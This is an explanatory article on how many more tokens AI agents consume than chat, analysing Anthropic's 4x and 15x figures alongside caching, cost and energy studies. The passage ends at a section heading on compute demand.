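# How many more tokens AI agents use than chat, and what this means for computing demand

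## What did Anthropic report about the tokens used by agents and chat?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, reported that its agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat interaction, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Both figures come from a single sentence in *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering post published on June 13, 2025. People estimating what AI agents will cost, or how many chips they will need, have repeated that sentence ever since.

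A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often part of a word. When someone messages a chatbot, the software sends the model a stretch of text, called the context, and the model continues it one token at a time. The context includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the new message. Tokens in the context are input tokens, and tokens the model generates are output tokens, including any reasoning before the answer and any request to use a tool. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the software sends the earlier conversation again each time. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. Every token takes some computation, so token counts matter to people who plan data centers.

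In chat, a person reads each answer and chooses what to ask next, while an agent chooses its next step itself. Anthropic defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". For example, the model calls a web search tool, and the software around it, known as the harness, runs the search and adds the results to the context. The model then searches again, tries another tool or writes its answer. One question from a user may lead to dozens of calls. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one task. A token multiplier is the number of tokens an agent or multi-agent system uses divided by the number used in a stated chat baseline.

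### How the Research system works

Anthropic's post describes Research, a Claude feature that searches the web, a user's Google Workspace and other connected services, then writes a report with citations. One of Anthropic's test questions asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms.

A question like that goes first to a lead agent, which makes a plan and saves it to a memory outside its context. It does this because the system truncates any context that grows beyond 200,000 tokens, and the plan could be lost. The lead agent then splits the question into subtasks and starts three to five subagents in parallel. It gives each one an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and boundaries for its task.

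Each subagent has its own context. It searches, evaluates the results, searches again, and returns its findings to the lead agent, which combines them and decides whether more research is needed. If so, the lead agent can change its strategy or start more subagents. Otherwise it passes the documents and the report to a citation agent, which finds the places in the sources that support each claim. The finished report then goes to the user.

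The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, a post on his weblog, wrote that this account had ended his skepticism about multi-agent systems. He thought their main benefit was getting around the 200,000-token limit, since five subagents can together read far more than one agent can hold in a single context. Each subagent reads a lot and passes on a little, so most of the tokens never reach the lead agent or the user. Anthropic reported that working in parallel also cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. This saves time rather than tokens, because the subagents still have to read everything.

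Token use also depends on the prompts. Early versions of the system started 50 subagents for simple queries and searched the web endlessly for sources that did not exist. Anthropic dealt with such errors mainly by rewriting the prompts. The same models with worse prompts would presumably have produced a different multiplier.

### What the extra tokens bought

Anthropic tested the design on an internal research evaluation. A team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4, a cheaper model, as subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Anthropic doesn't give the two scores, but the percentage is probably a relative gain, so if the single agent had scored 40 points, the team would have scored about 76. The team found the answers to the board-member question, while the single agent searched slowly, in sequence, and failed to find them.

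The multi-agent system probably used more tokens than the single agent it was compared with. Anthropic attributes the success of its multi-agent design mainly to the number of tokens it can use, saying that several agents together "help spend enough tokens" to reach an answer. If so, a good part of the 90.2% gain came from the additional tokens rather than the division of labor. The figure has also been repeated without its context, including by Anthropic. Its later guide for businesses, *Building Effective AI Agents*, gives 90.2% as the margin by which multi-agent systems beat single agents on complex tasks with several independent directions, but doesn't name the models Anthropic compared.

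Anthropic supports its claim about using enough tokens with results from BrowseComp, which tests how well browsing agents locate hard-to-find information. Token usage alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and token usage, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

Variance measures how widely results spread around their mean, and is calculated as the average squared distance from it. A factor explains 80% of the variance if predictions from that factor alone have an average squared error one fifth as large as the variance. For a straight-line fit, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89, which is high.

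Anthropic's 80% figure does not show that an agent would succeed more often with more tokens. An agent with a promising lead has reason to keep reading, and one without a lead may stop early, so progress can increase token use as well as result from it. A stronger model may also both search for longer and reason better. Tool calls and tokens overlap because every search adds its results to the context, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The 80% also depends on which runs were analyzed, and Anthropic does not describe the runs behind its percentages. Token use will explain a lot if many runs stopped after a page or two, but it might explain little if all of them had plenty of tokens. A better test would keep the model and the questions the same and vary only the token allowance.

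A share of variance also doesn't measure how much doubling the tokens would improve performance. Anthropic reported that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 brought a larger gain than doubling the token budget on the older model. Better models can therefore replace some of the tokens, which is a reason to be careful with a multiplier from 2025. The models in the post date from the middle of that year, and by November 2026 Anthropic was advising developers on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

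### What the 4 and the 15 leave open

If both figures use the same chat baseline, a multi-agent system uses 15/4 = 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. Rounding alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 3.2 to 4.4, because the original figures could be any values that round to 15 and 4.

A bigger uncertainty is whether agents and chat were given similar tasks. Anthropic says the figures are typical "in our data", which sounds like a record of ordinary use. People probably bring harder questions to a research tool than to a chatbot. If so, part of the 15-fold difference comes from the questions, and sending an ordinary chat question through the Research system would not necessarily use 15 times as many tokens. The 3.75 is also a ratio between two typical values, so it may not hold for a single task done both ways.

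Where Anthropic gives the figures, it does not say how long the baseline chat is, or whether it means one question and answer or a whole conversation. Estimates of computing demand based on these figures can therefore vary widely with the assumed length. If the average chat takes 2,000 tokens, fifteen times that is 30,000, but if it takes 20,000, the same multiplier gives 300,000, more than a single Claude context could hold at the time.

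Anthropic also does not specify how it counted repeated tokens. An agent that makes twenty calls sends its opening instructions twenty times, and the reported totals might include all twenty copies or only one. They might also include or leave out cached tokens, which the system processed and stored during an earlier call and can reuse at a lower price.

Anthropic also didn't report how many interactions it measured, over what period, or from which products, nor how much token use varied between them. "Typically" could refer to a mean or a median, which can differ greatly when a few runs are enormous. A handful of queries that each started 50 subagents would raise the mean but barely change the median.

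### When Anthropic recommends several agents

Anthropic presented it as a drawback that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as chat. In the passage Willison quotes, it adds that a multi-agent system makes economic sense only for tasks valuable enough to pay for the better performance. Suitable tasks can be split into many parallel parts, involve more information than one context window can hold, or need many complex tools.

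Anthropic wrote in June 2025 that most coding was a poor fit for multi-agent systems, because it had fewer parts than research that agents could really do in parallel and because agents were not yet good at coordinating with one another in real time. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool* asked why, in that case, software projects have more than one developer.

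Anthropic's advice to programmers has since become somewhat more favorable to using multiple agents. *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) recommends subagents when a job requires reading dozens of files or can be split into independent pieces. It still advises against them for small fixes, edits to the same file, and work in which each step needs the full output of the one before. But in October 2026 Anthropic published advice on folding subagents back into the main agent, saying that using fewer can improve quality and reduce cost. Less than three weeks later it described a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. "Multi-agent system" can now mean anything from a few subagents to a team of that size, so a single multiplier is unlikely to fit the whole range.

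### Anthropic's later figures

In January 2026 Anthropic issued guidance on when to use multi-agent systems. *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (Coleman, 2026) reported that the company's engineers found these systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The extra tokens come from copying context to several agents, passing messages between them, and summarizing results at each handoff. The ratio of 3.75 implied by the June 2025 figures falls near the bottom of this range. The newer comparison is more useful for a developer choosing between designs because it is meant to compare them on equivalent tasks. But its baseline is a single agent, so the range doesn't directly measure how many more tokens agents use than chat.

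Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run "agent teams", which are several sessions working together, each with its own context. As of August 2026, Anthropic's documentation put the token use of these teams at approximately 7 times that of a standard session when the teammates run in plan mode, in which they explore the code and propose an approach before changing anything. The documentation also describes token use as roughly proportional to team size, so the multiple of 7 must apply to teams of a particular size.

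Multiplying this 7 by the earlier 4 would suggest that an agent team uses 28 times as many tokens as a chat. That calculation is valid only if a standard Claude Code session uses 4 times as many tokens as a chat, which is doubtful because Anthropic warns that one debugging session can use more tokens than a day of chat. The 7 also doesn't describe the usual way of running several agents in Claude Code. Agent teams were still experimental and off by default in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, which says ordinary subagents use fewer tokens because they return only summarized results to the main agent.

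Anthropic tends not to give figures when it compares its current agents with chat. As of November 2026, its *Claude Enterprise consumption guide* warns administrators that Claude Code and Claude Cowork, an agent for multi-step office work, use tokens at a significantly higher rate than standard chat, but it does not quantify the difference for either. It attributes Claude Code's higher use to system prompts, file contents, tool calls and reasoning over many turns, and Cowork's to intermediate steps that users may never see.

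## Why do agents use more tokens, and how much more do they cost?

Agents use more tokens than chat mainly because they call the model many times for one request, and the harness sends the whole context again with every call. Suppose an agent starts with a context of c tokens and adds a tokens at each step, where a step is one call to the model plus any tools it uses before the next call. The model reads c tokens at step 1, c + a at step 2, c + 2a at step 3, and c + (n − 1)a at step n. Over n steps the total input is

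nc + an(n − 1)/2

The second part grows with roughly the square of the number of steps, so one long run uses far more tokens than several short runs with the same total number of steps.

A hypothetical agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. Each of its 30 steps adds 2,000 tokens, of which the model writes 300 and the tools return the rest. Because the model rereads all the earlier tokens at each step, it reads 1,170,000 tokens and writes 9,000, for a total of 1,179,000. With 60 steps, the total would be about 4.2 million, or 3.5 times as many.

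If a five-turn chat starts with 600 tokens and each turn adds a 600-token answer and a 100-token follow-up question, the chat uses 13,000 tokens in total. The agent uses about 91 times as many.

Most of the difference comes from processing the same text repeatedly. If each piece of text counts only once, the agent handled 68,300 tokens and the chat 4,000, a ratio of about 17. The ratio of 91, which counts the repeats, is also correct for the same agent and chat.

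Splitting the agent's work among subagents can save tokens. If three subagents take 10 steps each, no context grows beyond about 28,000 tokens, and together they use 579,000 tokens, about half as many as the single agent. This total excludes the lead agent's tokens.

| | Five-turn chat | One agent, 30 steps | Three subagents, 10 steps each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 10,000 | 1,170,000 | 570,000 |
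| Output tokens | 3,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Total | 13,000 | 1,179,000 | 579,000 |

This assumes that the amount of work stays fixed, which it often doesn't. Subagents may repeat one another's searches, and developers often add them so that the system can read more. But the three subagents could take about 47 steps in total before they used as many tokens as the single agent did in 30. Multi-agent systems therefore use more tokens mainly when they do more work or repeat it. Anthropic's figures imply a ratio of 3.75, so its multi-agent systems probably read much more than its single agents.

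### What agents read and write

Real agents have much larger contexts than the invented one. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 13.5 million sessions with GitHub Copilot's coding agent from one week in June 2026. The median call had about 68,000 input tokens and 247 output tokens, not counting reasoning. Earlier studies of ordinary text calls found medians of 750 input tokens and 105 output tokens. Most of the agent's input was text that had built up during the session. On average, conversation history filled 48% of the context and messages from tool calls another 28%, while the developer's standing instructions took up 14%.

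The research firm SemiAnalysis recorded even longer contexts for AgentX, a benchmark that replays real Claude Code sessions to test chips and the software that runs models on them. Its *AgentX v1.0 methodology* reports that the median call in the 393 sessions had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. These figures describe long coding jobs rather than all use of Claude Code, because SemiAnalysis left out sessions with fewer than 20 calls. Earlier versions of the benchmark used single calls with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, which *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) calls an inaccurate way to measure real workloads.

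Very little of what agents write is addressed to the user. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with two open models, Gemma and Qwen, on five sets of test tasks. With reasoning on, reasoning made up 46–68% of Gemma's output and 29–41% of Qwen's. With reasoning off, tool calls made up 88–98% of Gemma's output and 70–82% of Qwen's. Tool calls include the code an agent writes into files, so they often contain the work the user asked for. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected sessions from 43 developers and found that reasoning made up 41% of the output of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

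Reasoning adds output at each step, but it can save tokens overall by reducing the number of steps. On a set of data analysis tasks, Gemma averaged 18 turns with reasoning and 109 without. Much of the difference came from the model without reasoning repeatedly trying and failing to edit files. It made 2,757 attempts, 95% of which failed, and one run lasted 786 turns. Liu and colleagues found a milder form of this in ordinary use, where about 9% of user requests set off a series of failures and retries, with a median of 36 calls to the model.

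### How caching works

Providers use caching to avoid processing the same text at every step. When a model processes a token, it computes numbers, called keys and values, that it uses to process later tokens. The server can store these in a KV cache. If the next call begins with exactly the same text, the server loads the stored numbers and processes only what follows. If something near the start of the context changes, the server has to process everything from that point on again.

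This arrangement suits agents well because each call normally repeats the previous one and adds a little at the end. SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* notes that the cached share of the input approaches 100% as a session gets longer. In the invented example, 94% of the agent's input tokens are repeats. For the AgentX sessions, which had a median of 43 turns, vLLM (2026), the team behind a widely used open-source program for running models, reports a cache hit rate above 96%.

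Pauses cause most cache misses, because servers don't keep caches indefinitely. In the Copilot data, the cache held about 45% of the input for the first call after a user's message, 86% for the second and 92–94% for later ones. If the user had been away for more than ten minutes, almost none of the input was still cached. After a switch between models, only 8% was cached, because one model cannot use another's keys and values.

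Zhu and colleagues found that 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache, and that only about 19% of the remainder was new text. Most of the rest was text that the model had already processed but the server had since discarded from the cache. A long pause in a developer's work can therefore raise the bill, because the model has to process the discarded text again. They put the cost of cache misses after such pauses at no more than 12.8% of the total bill.

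### From tokens to cost

Providers charge different prices for fresh input, cached and output tokens. For Claude Sonnet 5, OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) lists $2 per million fresh input tokens, $0.20 per million cached tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The cache discount is larger on some newer models. Anthropic charges one twentieth of the fresh input price for cached tokens on Claude Opus 5.5 and one fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. It charges 1.25 times the input price to store text in the cache for five minutes, or 2 times to store it for an hour.

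OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to models from many companies, sorts customer accounts into agentic and human use by signs such as how often they call tools. In September 2026, just under 90% of agentic tokens were cached and about 1% were output, including reasoning. For human use, about 12% of tokens were output and most were still fresh input.

A million agentic tokens cost about $0.51 at Sonnet 5 prices if 87% are cached, 12% are fresh input and 1% are output. Without caching, they would cost $2.08. The $0.51 excludes the charge for storing text in the cache, which would add about $0.06 at Anthropic's five-minute rate if the agent stored all its fresh input.

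The cost multiplier is the token multiplier times the average price of an agent's tokens, divided by the average price of chat tokens. OpenRouter doesn't give a full breakdown of tokens for human use, so the chat price depends on an assumed mix. If 55% of chat tokens are fresh input, 33% cached and 12% output, a million of them cost about $2.37, half of it for output. That is 4.6 times the average price of agent tokens. At these prices, an agent that used 15 times as many tokens as a chat would cost about 3.3 times as much, and one that used 4 times as many would cost about 0.9 times as much.

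The assumed split for chat makes little difference. As long as 12% of chat tokens are output and most are fresh input, 15 times the tokens cost between 2.6 and 3.4 times as much. The agent's mix of tokens matters more, and the mix behind Anthropic's figures is unknown. In January 2026, only about 60% of agentic tokens on OpenRouter were cached. If an agent had that share of cached tokens and 1% output, 15 times the tokens would cost about 6.3 times as much. With the same output share and no caching, they would cost about 13 times as much.

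The conversion also works only for multipliers that count repeated text every time the model reads it. At Sonnet 5 prices, with every repeat cached, the invented agent costs about $0.45 and the chat about $0.04. This cost ratio of roughly 12 is far below the token multiplier of 91 but fairly close to the multiplier of 17 from counting each piece of text once. If Anthropic counted text only once, the cost ratios of 3.3 and 0.9 for its agents could be much too low.

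Caching also reduces the savings from splitting work among subagents. The three subagents use 51% fewer tokens than the single agent but cost only about 20% less, because most of the tokens they avoid are cheap cached ones and each subagent has to process its own starting context.

Cached tokens are cheap, but their cost adds up over a long session. Alderson's *Watch out for cache read costs* calculates the price of a hypothetical session on Claude Opus 5 that starts with 60,000 tokens and adds 5,500 per turn. It costs $2.32 after 20 turns and $21.34 after 100, so five times the turns cost about nine times as much. Cached tokens account for 45% of the cost at 20 turns and 76% at 100. They made up 87% of the cost of a real $12.93 conversation described in *expensively quadratic*, a post by exe.dev, a company that makes a coding agent. The post recommends starting new conversations more often,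 even though the agent then has to reread some material.

Cached tokens made up about a third of the bill in OpenRouter's example, but 59.5% in the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected. About 95% of all tokens in those sessions were cached, compared with 87% in OpenRouter's example, so there was less fresh input to pay for. A high cached share of the bill can therefore be a sign that caching is working well. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) covers one developer's use of Claude Code over 28 days, with 99.3% of input cached. Caching cut the bill by 88.6%, to an average of $0.57 per million tokens, on models priced at $5 per million tokens of fresh input.

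### What cached tokens still demand

Price is only a rough guide to computing work, partly because providers set prices to make money. Alderson estimated that the 100-turn session would occupy about 10 gigabytes of memory for 3.3 hours. The $16.31 charge for cached tokens would then be about $0.50 per gigabyte-hour, while Amazon rents ordinary server memory for less than a cent per gigabyte-hour. Alderson acknowledged that this comparison leaves out the expensive networking needed to get each cache to the right chip at the right time, but the gap is wide enough to suggest a large markup.

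Caching avoids most of the work of rereading old text, but the server has to store the cached numbers. While the model is generating, they must be quickly accessible, so they are normally kept in the chip's own fast memory, which is scarce. Between steps, the server can move them to ordinary memory or flash drives and bring them back later. The cache's size depends on the model. According to Alderson, DeepSeek's compressed design fits a million tokens into about 5 gigabytes. Alderson's estimate for Opus 5 assumed a cache six times as large per token. At that larger size, the median AgentX context would take up more than 4 gigabytes.

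Performance can fall suddenly when the fast memory runs out. Yuan and colleagues ran a growing number of agents at once on two Nvidia H100 chips. The share of input that came from the cache fell from 99% with 15 agents to 17% with 20, because the server kept discarding contexts that it would soon need again. Generation slowed from 30 to 17 tokens per second for each request, so the 20 agents together probably generated fewer tokens per second than the 15 had.

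Keeping caches for longer avoids some reprocessing but takes more memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate that keeping them for an hour instead of a minute would raise the hit rate from 85% to 99%. But the caches of waiting sessions would then need about five times as much memory as the caches of sessions that are generating, up from 0.7 times. Google charges directly for storage time. On Gemini 3.7 Flash, storing a million cached tokens for an hour costs $0.50 until the end of 2026, almost seven times the price of reading them once.

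Cached tokens also slow down output, because standard models use the whole context to generate each new token. In the Codex sessions, median generation speed fell from about 74 tokens per second with 12,000 tokens of input to about 55 with 185,000, although other differences between the sessions may have contributed.

Yuan and colleagues found that, when memory was sufficient, generating output took 91–99% of the model's running time, even though the agents read at least 50 times as many tokens as they wrote. The total of cached input, fresh input and output tokens is therefore a poor measure of how many chips an agent needs.

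## Why do other measurements range from 2 times to over 1,000 times?

Token multipliers for agents vary widely mainly because researchers choose different tasks and baselines. The largest multipliers compare a long coding job with a short conversation about something else. The smallest compare a model's token use on the same short task with and without a harness. Some widely repeated figures measure electricity rather than tokens.

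### Coding agents and coding chats

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that coding agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as multi-turn chats about code, and 3,500 times as many as single-turn questions about code. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, using an open-source harness called OpenHands. Each problem is a real issue from a software project on GitHub, with tests that check the fix. Every model attempted every problem four times, for 16,000 runs in total. The agent explored the project's files, edited code and ran tests without human help.

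The chats came from a 2023 dataset of coding conversations, drawn from a collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT. The study didn't test a chatbot on the SWE-bench problems, so the 1,200 figure compares agents repairing real software projects with people discussing other, probably smaller, programming questions. The chats also predate models that reason at length before answering. The single-turn questions came from CRUXEval, a 2024 benchmark that tests whether models can work out what short Python functions do.

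For the agents, Bai and colleagues added up the tokens recorded at every call, so repeated input counts each time, even when it comes from the cache. They don't explain in the main text or the appendices how they counted the chat tokens. If they counted the text of each conversation only once, their figure of 1,200 times is too high for a like-for-like comparison. In the invented five-turn chat from the previous section, counting repeats raises the total from 4,000 tokens to 13,000. A correction of that size would reduce 1,200 times to about 370.

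The size of the ratio suggests that the chats were short or that repeated tokens weren't counted. If an average agent run used 2 million tokens, the average conversation used only about 1,700, which is low for several turns that include code.

Token use also varies widely around the average. The problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. When a model worked on the same problem four times, the run with the most tokens used about twice as many as the run with the fewest on average, and up to 30 times as many in extreme cases. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same problems, so a study of GPT-5 alone would have produced a much lower multiplier.

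These differences seem to come from how each model works rather than from which problems it can solve. The models ranked similarly by token use on the 230 problems that all of them solved and on the 100 that none of them solved. Experts' difficulty ratings predicted token use only weakly. Of the problems they expected to take a developer less than 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

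### Do more tokens bring better results?

Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then leveled off. When they ranked runs by output tokens instead, accuracy fell in the runs with the most. In the expensive runs, agents viewed and edited the same files far more often. Among the models that used the most tokens, about half of all file actions repeated an earlier action on the same file.

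This qualifies Anthropic's finding that token use explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, because the ranking compares runs by the same model on the same problem. Persistence may help more in web research than in coding, since the next page might contain the answer. But Bai and colleagues did not set how many tokens each run could use. Some runs probably used many tokens because the agent had got stuck, and stopping those runs earlier would have saved tokens without producing a fix.

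Minsoo Rhu's team at KAIST in South Korea came closer to a controlled test in *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* (2025). The team varied how much work agents could do on 50 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles. One of the agents, Reflexion, reviews its failed attempts and tries again. More work improved its accuracy, but with steeply diminishing returns. Early on, an extra 8.7 seconds of running time improved accuracy by 4%. Later, the same improvement took an extra 269.5 seconds, 31 times as long.

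### The same task with and without a harness

Keeping the model and the task the same gives a fairer measure of what a harness adds. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, using 1,000 logs from research agents. Each log had about 12 sections, and the task was to list the sections that contained harmful errors. In the "Bare" method, the model got the question and the full log in a plain prompt and replied with its list. Claude Code and Codex got the same material and had to produce the same kind of answer.

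Claude Code used between 2.2 and 5.0 times as many tokens as Bare, depending on the model, and Codex used between 1.7 and 2.2 times as many.

| Model | Bare, tokens per log | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11,182 | 1.7 times | 2.2 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14,307 | 1.9 times | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.4 | 5,988 | 1.9 times | 3.1 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5,649 | 2.2 times | 5.0 times |

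The multipliers are low partly because the log is already in the prompt, so the agent doesn't need to search the web or open dozens of files. Bare, the baseline, also has to read the whole log, so it uses more tokens than a short chat would. The results measure what a harness adds to a short, self-contained task, not how many tokens the original research would have taken with and without an agent.

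Even here, the ratio depends on which tokens are counted. With DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Code used 7.8 times as many output tokens as Bare. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it used 1.9 times as many, because that model already wrote a lot in the Bare condition.

The extra tokens did not reliably improve the answers. Wang and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of flagged sections that contained errors with the share of errors found. Claude Code raised the score from 21.9 to 29.8 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but lowered it from 22.5 to 20.2 with DeepSeek-V3.2, while using five times the tokens with the latter.

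### Several agents against one

Wang and colleagues also tested DRIFT, a multi-agent system they built specifically for this task. One part lists the claims made in the log, another checks the evidence for them, and a third traces which later steps relied on unsupported claims. DRIFT used 1.6 to 4.7 times as many tokens as Bare and scored between 48 and 55 with every model. With three of the four models, it used fewer tokens than Claude Code. DRIFT's specialization gave it an advantage over a general coding agent, but the result still shows that a multi-agent system doesn't have to use more tokens than a single agent.

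The size of the job can matter more than the number of agents. *Tokenomics* (Salim, Latendresse and colleagues, 2026) measured token use on 30 tasks in ChatDev, a simulated software company in which agents play roles such as programmer and tester. The tasks ranged from generating Fibonacci numbers to building a chess game. Each used between 17,280 and 40,000 reasoning tokens, and reasoning made up an average of 21.6% of all tokens. If that share held for every task, the totals ran from about 80,000 to 185,000 tokens. A single agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged more than 1.5 million tokens per task on SWE-bench, over eight times the largest of those totals.

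Salim and colleagues measured how one system used its tokens, but they did not run the same tasks with a single agent or a chatbot, so we can't calculate a multiplier from their study. Code review, in which a programmer agent and a reviewer agent pass code back and forth, used 59.4% of the tokens on average, while writing the first version used 8.6%. Input made up 53.9% of the total, far below the share in the coding sessions described earlier.

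If every agent reads every other agent's work, total input grows with the square of the number of agents, according to *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026). If the agents work independently, it grows only in proportion to their number. Anthropic's Research system is closer to the independent arrangement because its subagents report to a lead agent rather than to one another.

Researchers can separate the effect of having several agents from the effect of using more tokens by giving single-agent and multi-agent systems the same token budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single agents with five multi-agent designs, including debates and teams that work on subtasks in parallel, on two sets of questions that require several facts. With equal budgets for reasoning tokens, the single agent did as well as or better than the multi-agent designs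 with Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini models, except when it could no longer make good use of its context.

That makes it more likely that much of the 90.2% gain Anthropic reported came from using more tokens. It isn't conclusive, because the budget covered only reasoning, so the two designs could still have read different amounts of input. A single agent would probably also struggle with material that doesn't fit in one context.

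### Energy per query

In July 2026, the Korea Times article *Advanced AI uses 136.5 times more electricity* publicized another large multiplier. The 136.5 figure comes from the same KAIST study and is the highest of four ratios. Rhu's team measured the electricity that graphics processors (GPUs) used while Reflexion and a second agent, LATS, answered HotpotQA questions. LATS explores several possible next steps and pursues the promising ones.

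With the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, a single chatbot reply used 2.55 watt-hours. Reflexion used 348.41 watt-hours per question, or 136.5 times as much, and LATS used 158.48, or 62.1 times as much. With the 8-billion-parameter version, Reflexion used 130.9 times as much energy as a chatbot reply, and LATS used 71.7 times as much.

The chatbot and the agents again did different tasks, since the chatbot replied to prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The team also chose the settings that gave each agent its highest accuracy, however much computing that took. KAIST announced the 348.41 watt-hours as the average for an AI agent with a 70-billion-parameter model, but LATS used less than half as much energy with the same model and answered 82% of questions correctly, compared with 67% for the agent behind KAIST's figure.

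Most of the 136.5-fold difference in energy comes from how long the agent ran. The Reflexion run took 720 seconds, about 113 times as long as the chatbot's 6.4-second reply. Dividing energy by time gives an average power of roughly 1,700 watts for the agent and 1,400 for the chatbot. The eight GPUs handled one request at a time, so a long run kept all of them occupied.

The same study supports a much lower multiplier for ReAct, a simpler agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools. When the team sent many requests at once, one GPU could sustain, per second, 6.4 chatbot replies, 2.6 ReAct runs on HotpotQA, or 1.2 ReAct runs on a simulated shopping task. Each ReAct run therefore used as much GPU capacity as 2.5 to 5.3 chatbot replies.

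The energy used per token depends on the model and how the provider runs it, so token counts alone don't determine energy use. In the KAIST experiments, the smaller Llama model used more tokens than the larger one to reach high accuracy, but less energy. With the smaller model, LATS answered 80% of the questions correctly using 22.76 watt-hours per question, about one fifteenth of what Reflexion used with the larger one. GPUs also draw power while they wait for tools, even though they produce no tokens during that time. This waiting took up to 54.5% of the running time on some tasks.

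Servers save energy by processing many requests together in a batch. *Where Should Agents Live?* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model used about 0.22 joules per token in batches of 16 requests and 0.02 joules in batches of 256. Batching also saves energy for chat, so it may change the ratio between agents and chat less than the absolute figures. KAIST's figure of 2.55 watt-hours for a chatbot reply is 7.5 times the median of 0.34 watt-hours that Microsoft researchers estimated in *Energy Use of AI Inference*, even though the Microsoft estimate was for much larger models. The Microsoft researchers found that estimates made outside production conditions can overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times.

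The Microsoft researchers also estimated that using 15 times as many tokens per query would raise the median energy 13-fold, to 4.32 watt-hours. The match with Anthropic's 15 is a coincidence. The Microsoft estimate is for models that do more computation to reach an answer, while most of an agent's extra tokens are input it has already processed, so the 13-fold increase doesn't directly apply to agents.

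The choice of baseline affects energy ratios as much as token ratios. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates and arrived at 0.34 watt-hours for a short chat answer, 4.7 for an answer with reasoning and 150 for a task given to a coding agent. The agent therefore used about 440 times as much energy as the short answer but only 32 times as much as the one with reasoning. Analysts calculated the agent figure from token counts rather than metering the electricity, so it depends on how much energy they assumed each token uses.

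### How one agent can produce the whole range

The invented agent from the previous section starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each step. Its multiplier ranges from about 3 to nearly 1,000 when only the length of its run and the chat baseline change. The single question and answer in the table is the first turn of the invented chat, which uses 1,200 tokens.

| Length of agent run | Compared with a five-turn chat | Compared with one question and answer |
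|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 2.8 times | 31 times |
| 10 steps | 15 times | 161 times |
| 30 steps | 91 times | 983 times |

These ratios count repeated input every time. If each piece of text counts once, the largest ratio falls from 983 to 57.

Matching the tasks usually lowers the multiplier, because the baseline then has to read much of the same material. Wang and colleagues' Bare method read the whole log, while the chats in Bai and colleagues' study didn't involve the software projects that the agents explored. But a matched baseline isn't always possible, because a plain chatbot can't open a project's files or run its tests. A person would have to paste in the code and report the results, and the token count would depend on how well they chose what to paste.

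A multiplier is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. In September 2026, Dell Taiwan said that moving from generative to agentic AI increases token use 300 to 600 times (Lee, 2026, *AI agents drive token use 300-600x, Dell Taiwan says*). Comparing long coding runs with short chats could easily produce such numbers. But Dell sells servers to companies that run AI on their own premises, and it made the claim at its own technology event, so the figure is best treated as a vendor's claim rather than a measurement.

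| Source | Comparison | Measure | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Agents and multi-agent systems with chat; matching of tasks unknown | Tokens; treatment of repeats unknown | 4 and 15 |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude Code with a plain prompt, same task | Input and output tokens | 2.2–5.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | DRIFT, a multi-agent system, with a plain prompt, same task | Input and output tokens | 1.6–4.7 |
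| Bai and colleagues | Coding agents with multi-turn coding chats, different tasks | Tokens, including agents' repeated input | 1,200 |
| Bai and colleagues | Coding agents with single-turn code questions, different tasks | Tokens, including agents' repeated input | 3,500 |
| *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* | Reflexion and LATS with chatbot replies, different tasks | GPU energy | 62.1–136.5 |
| *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* | ReAct with chatbot replies, different tasks | Serving capacity | 2.5–5.3 |
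| Bahi | A coding agent's task with a short chat answer | Estimated electricity | About 440 |
| Dell Taiwan, in Lee | Agentic with generative AI | Tokens, vendor's claim | 300–600 |

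## What do these multipliers imply for inference demand and compute forecasts?

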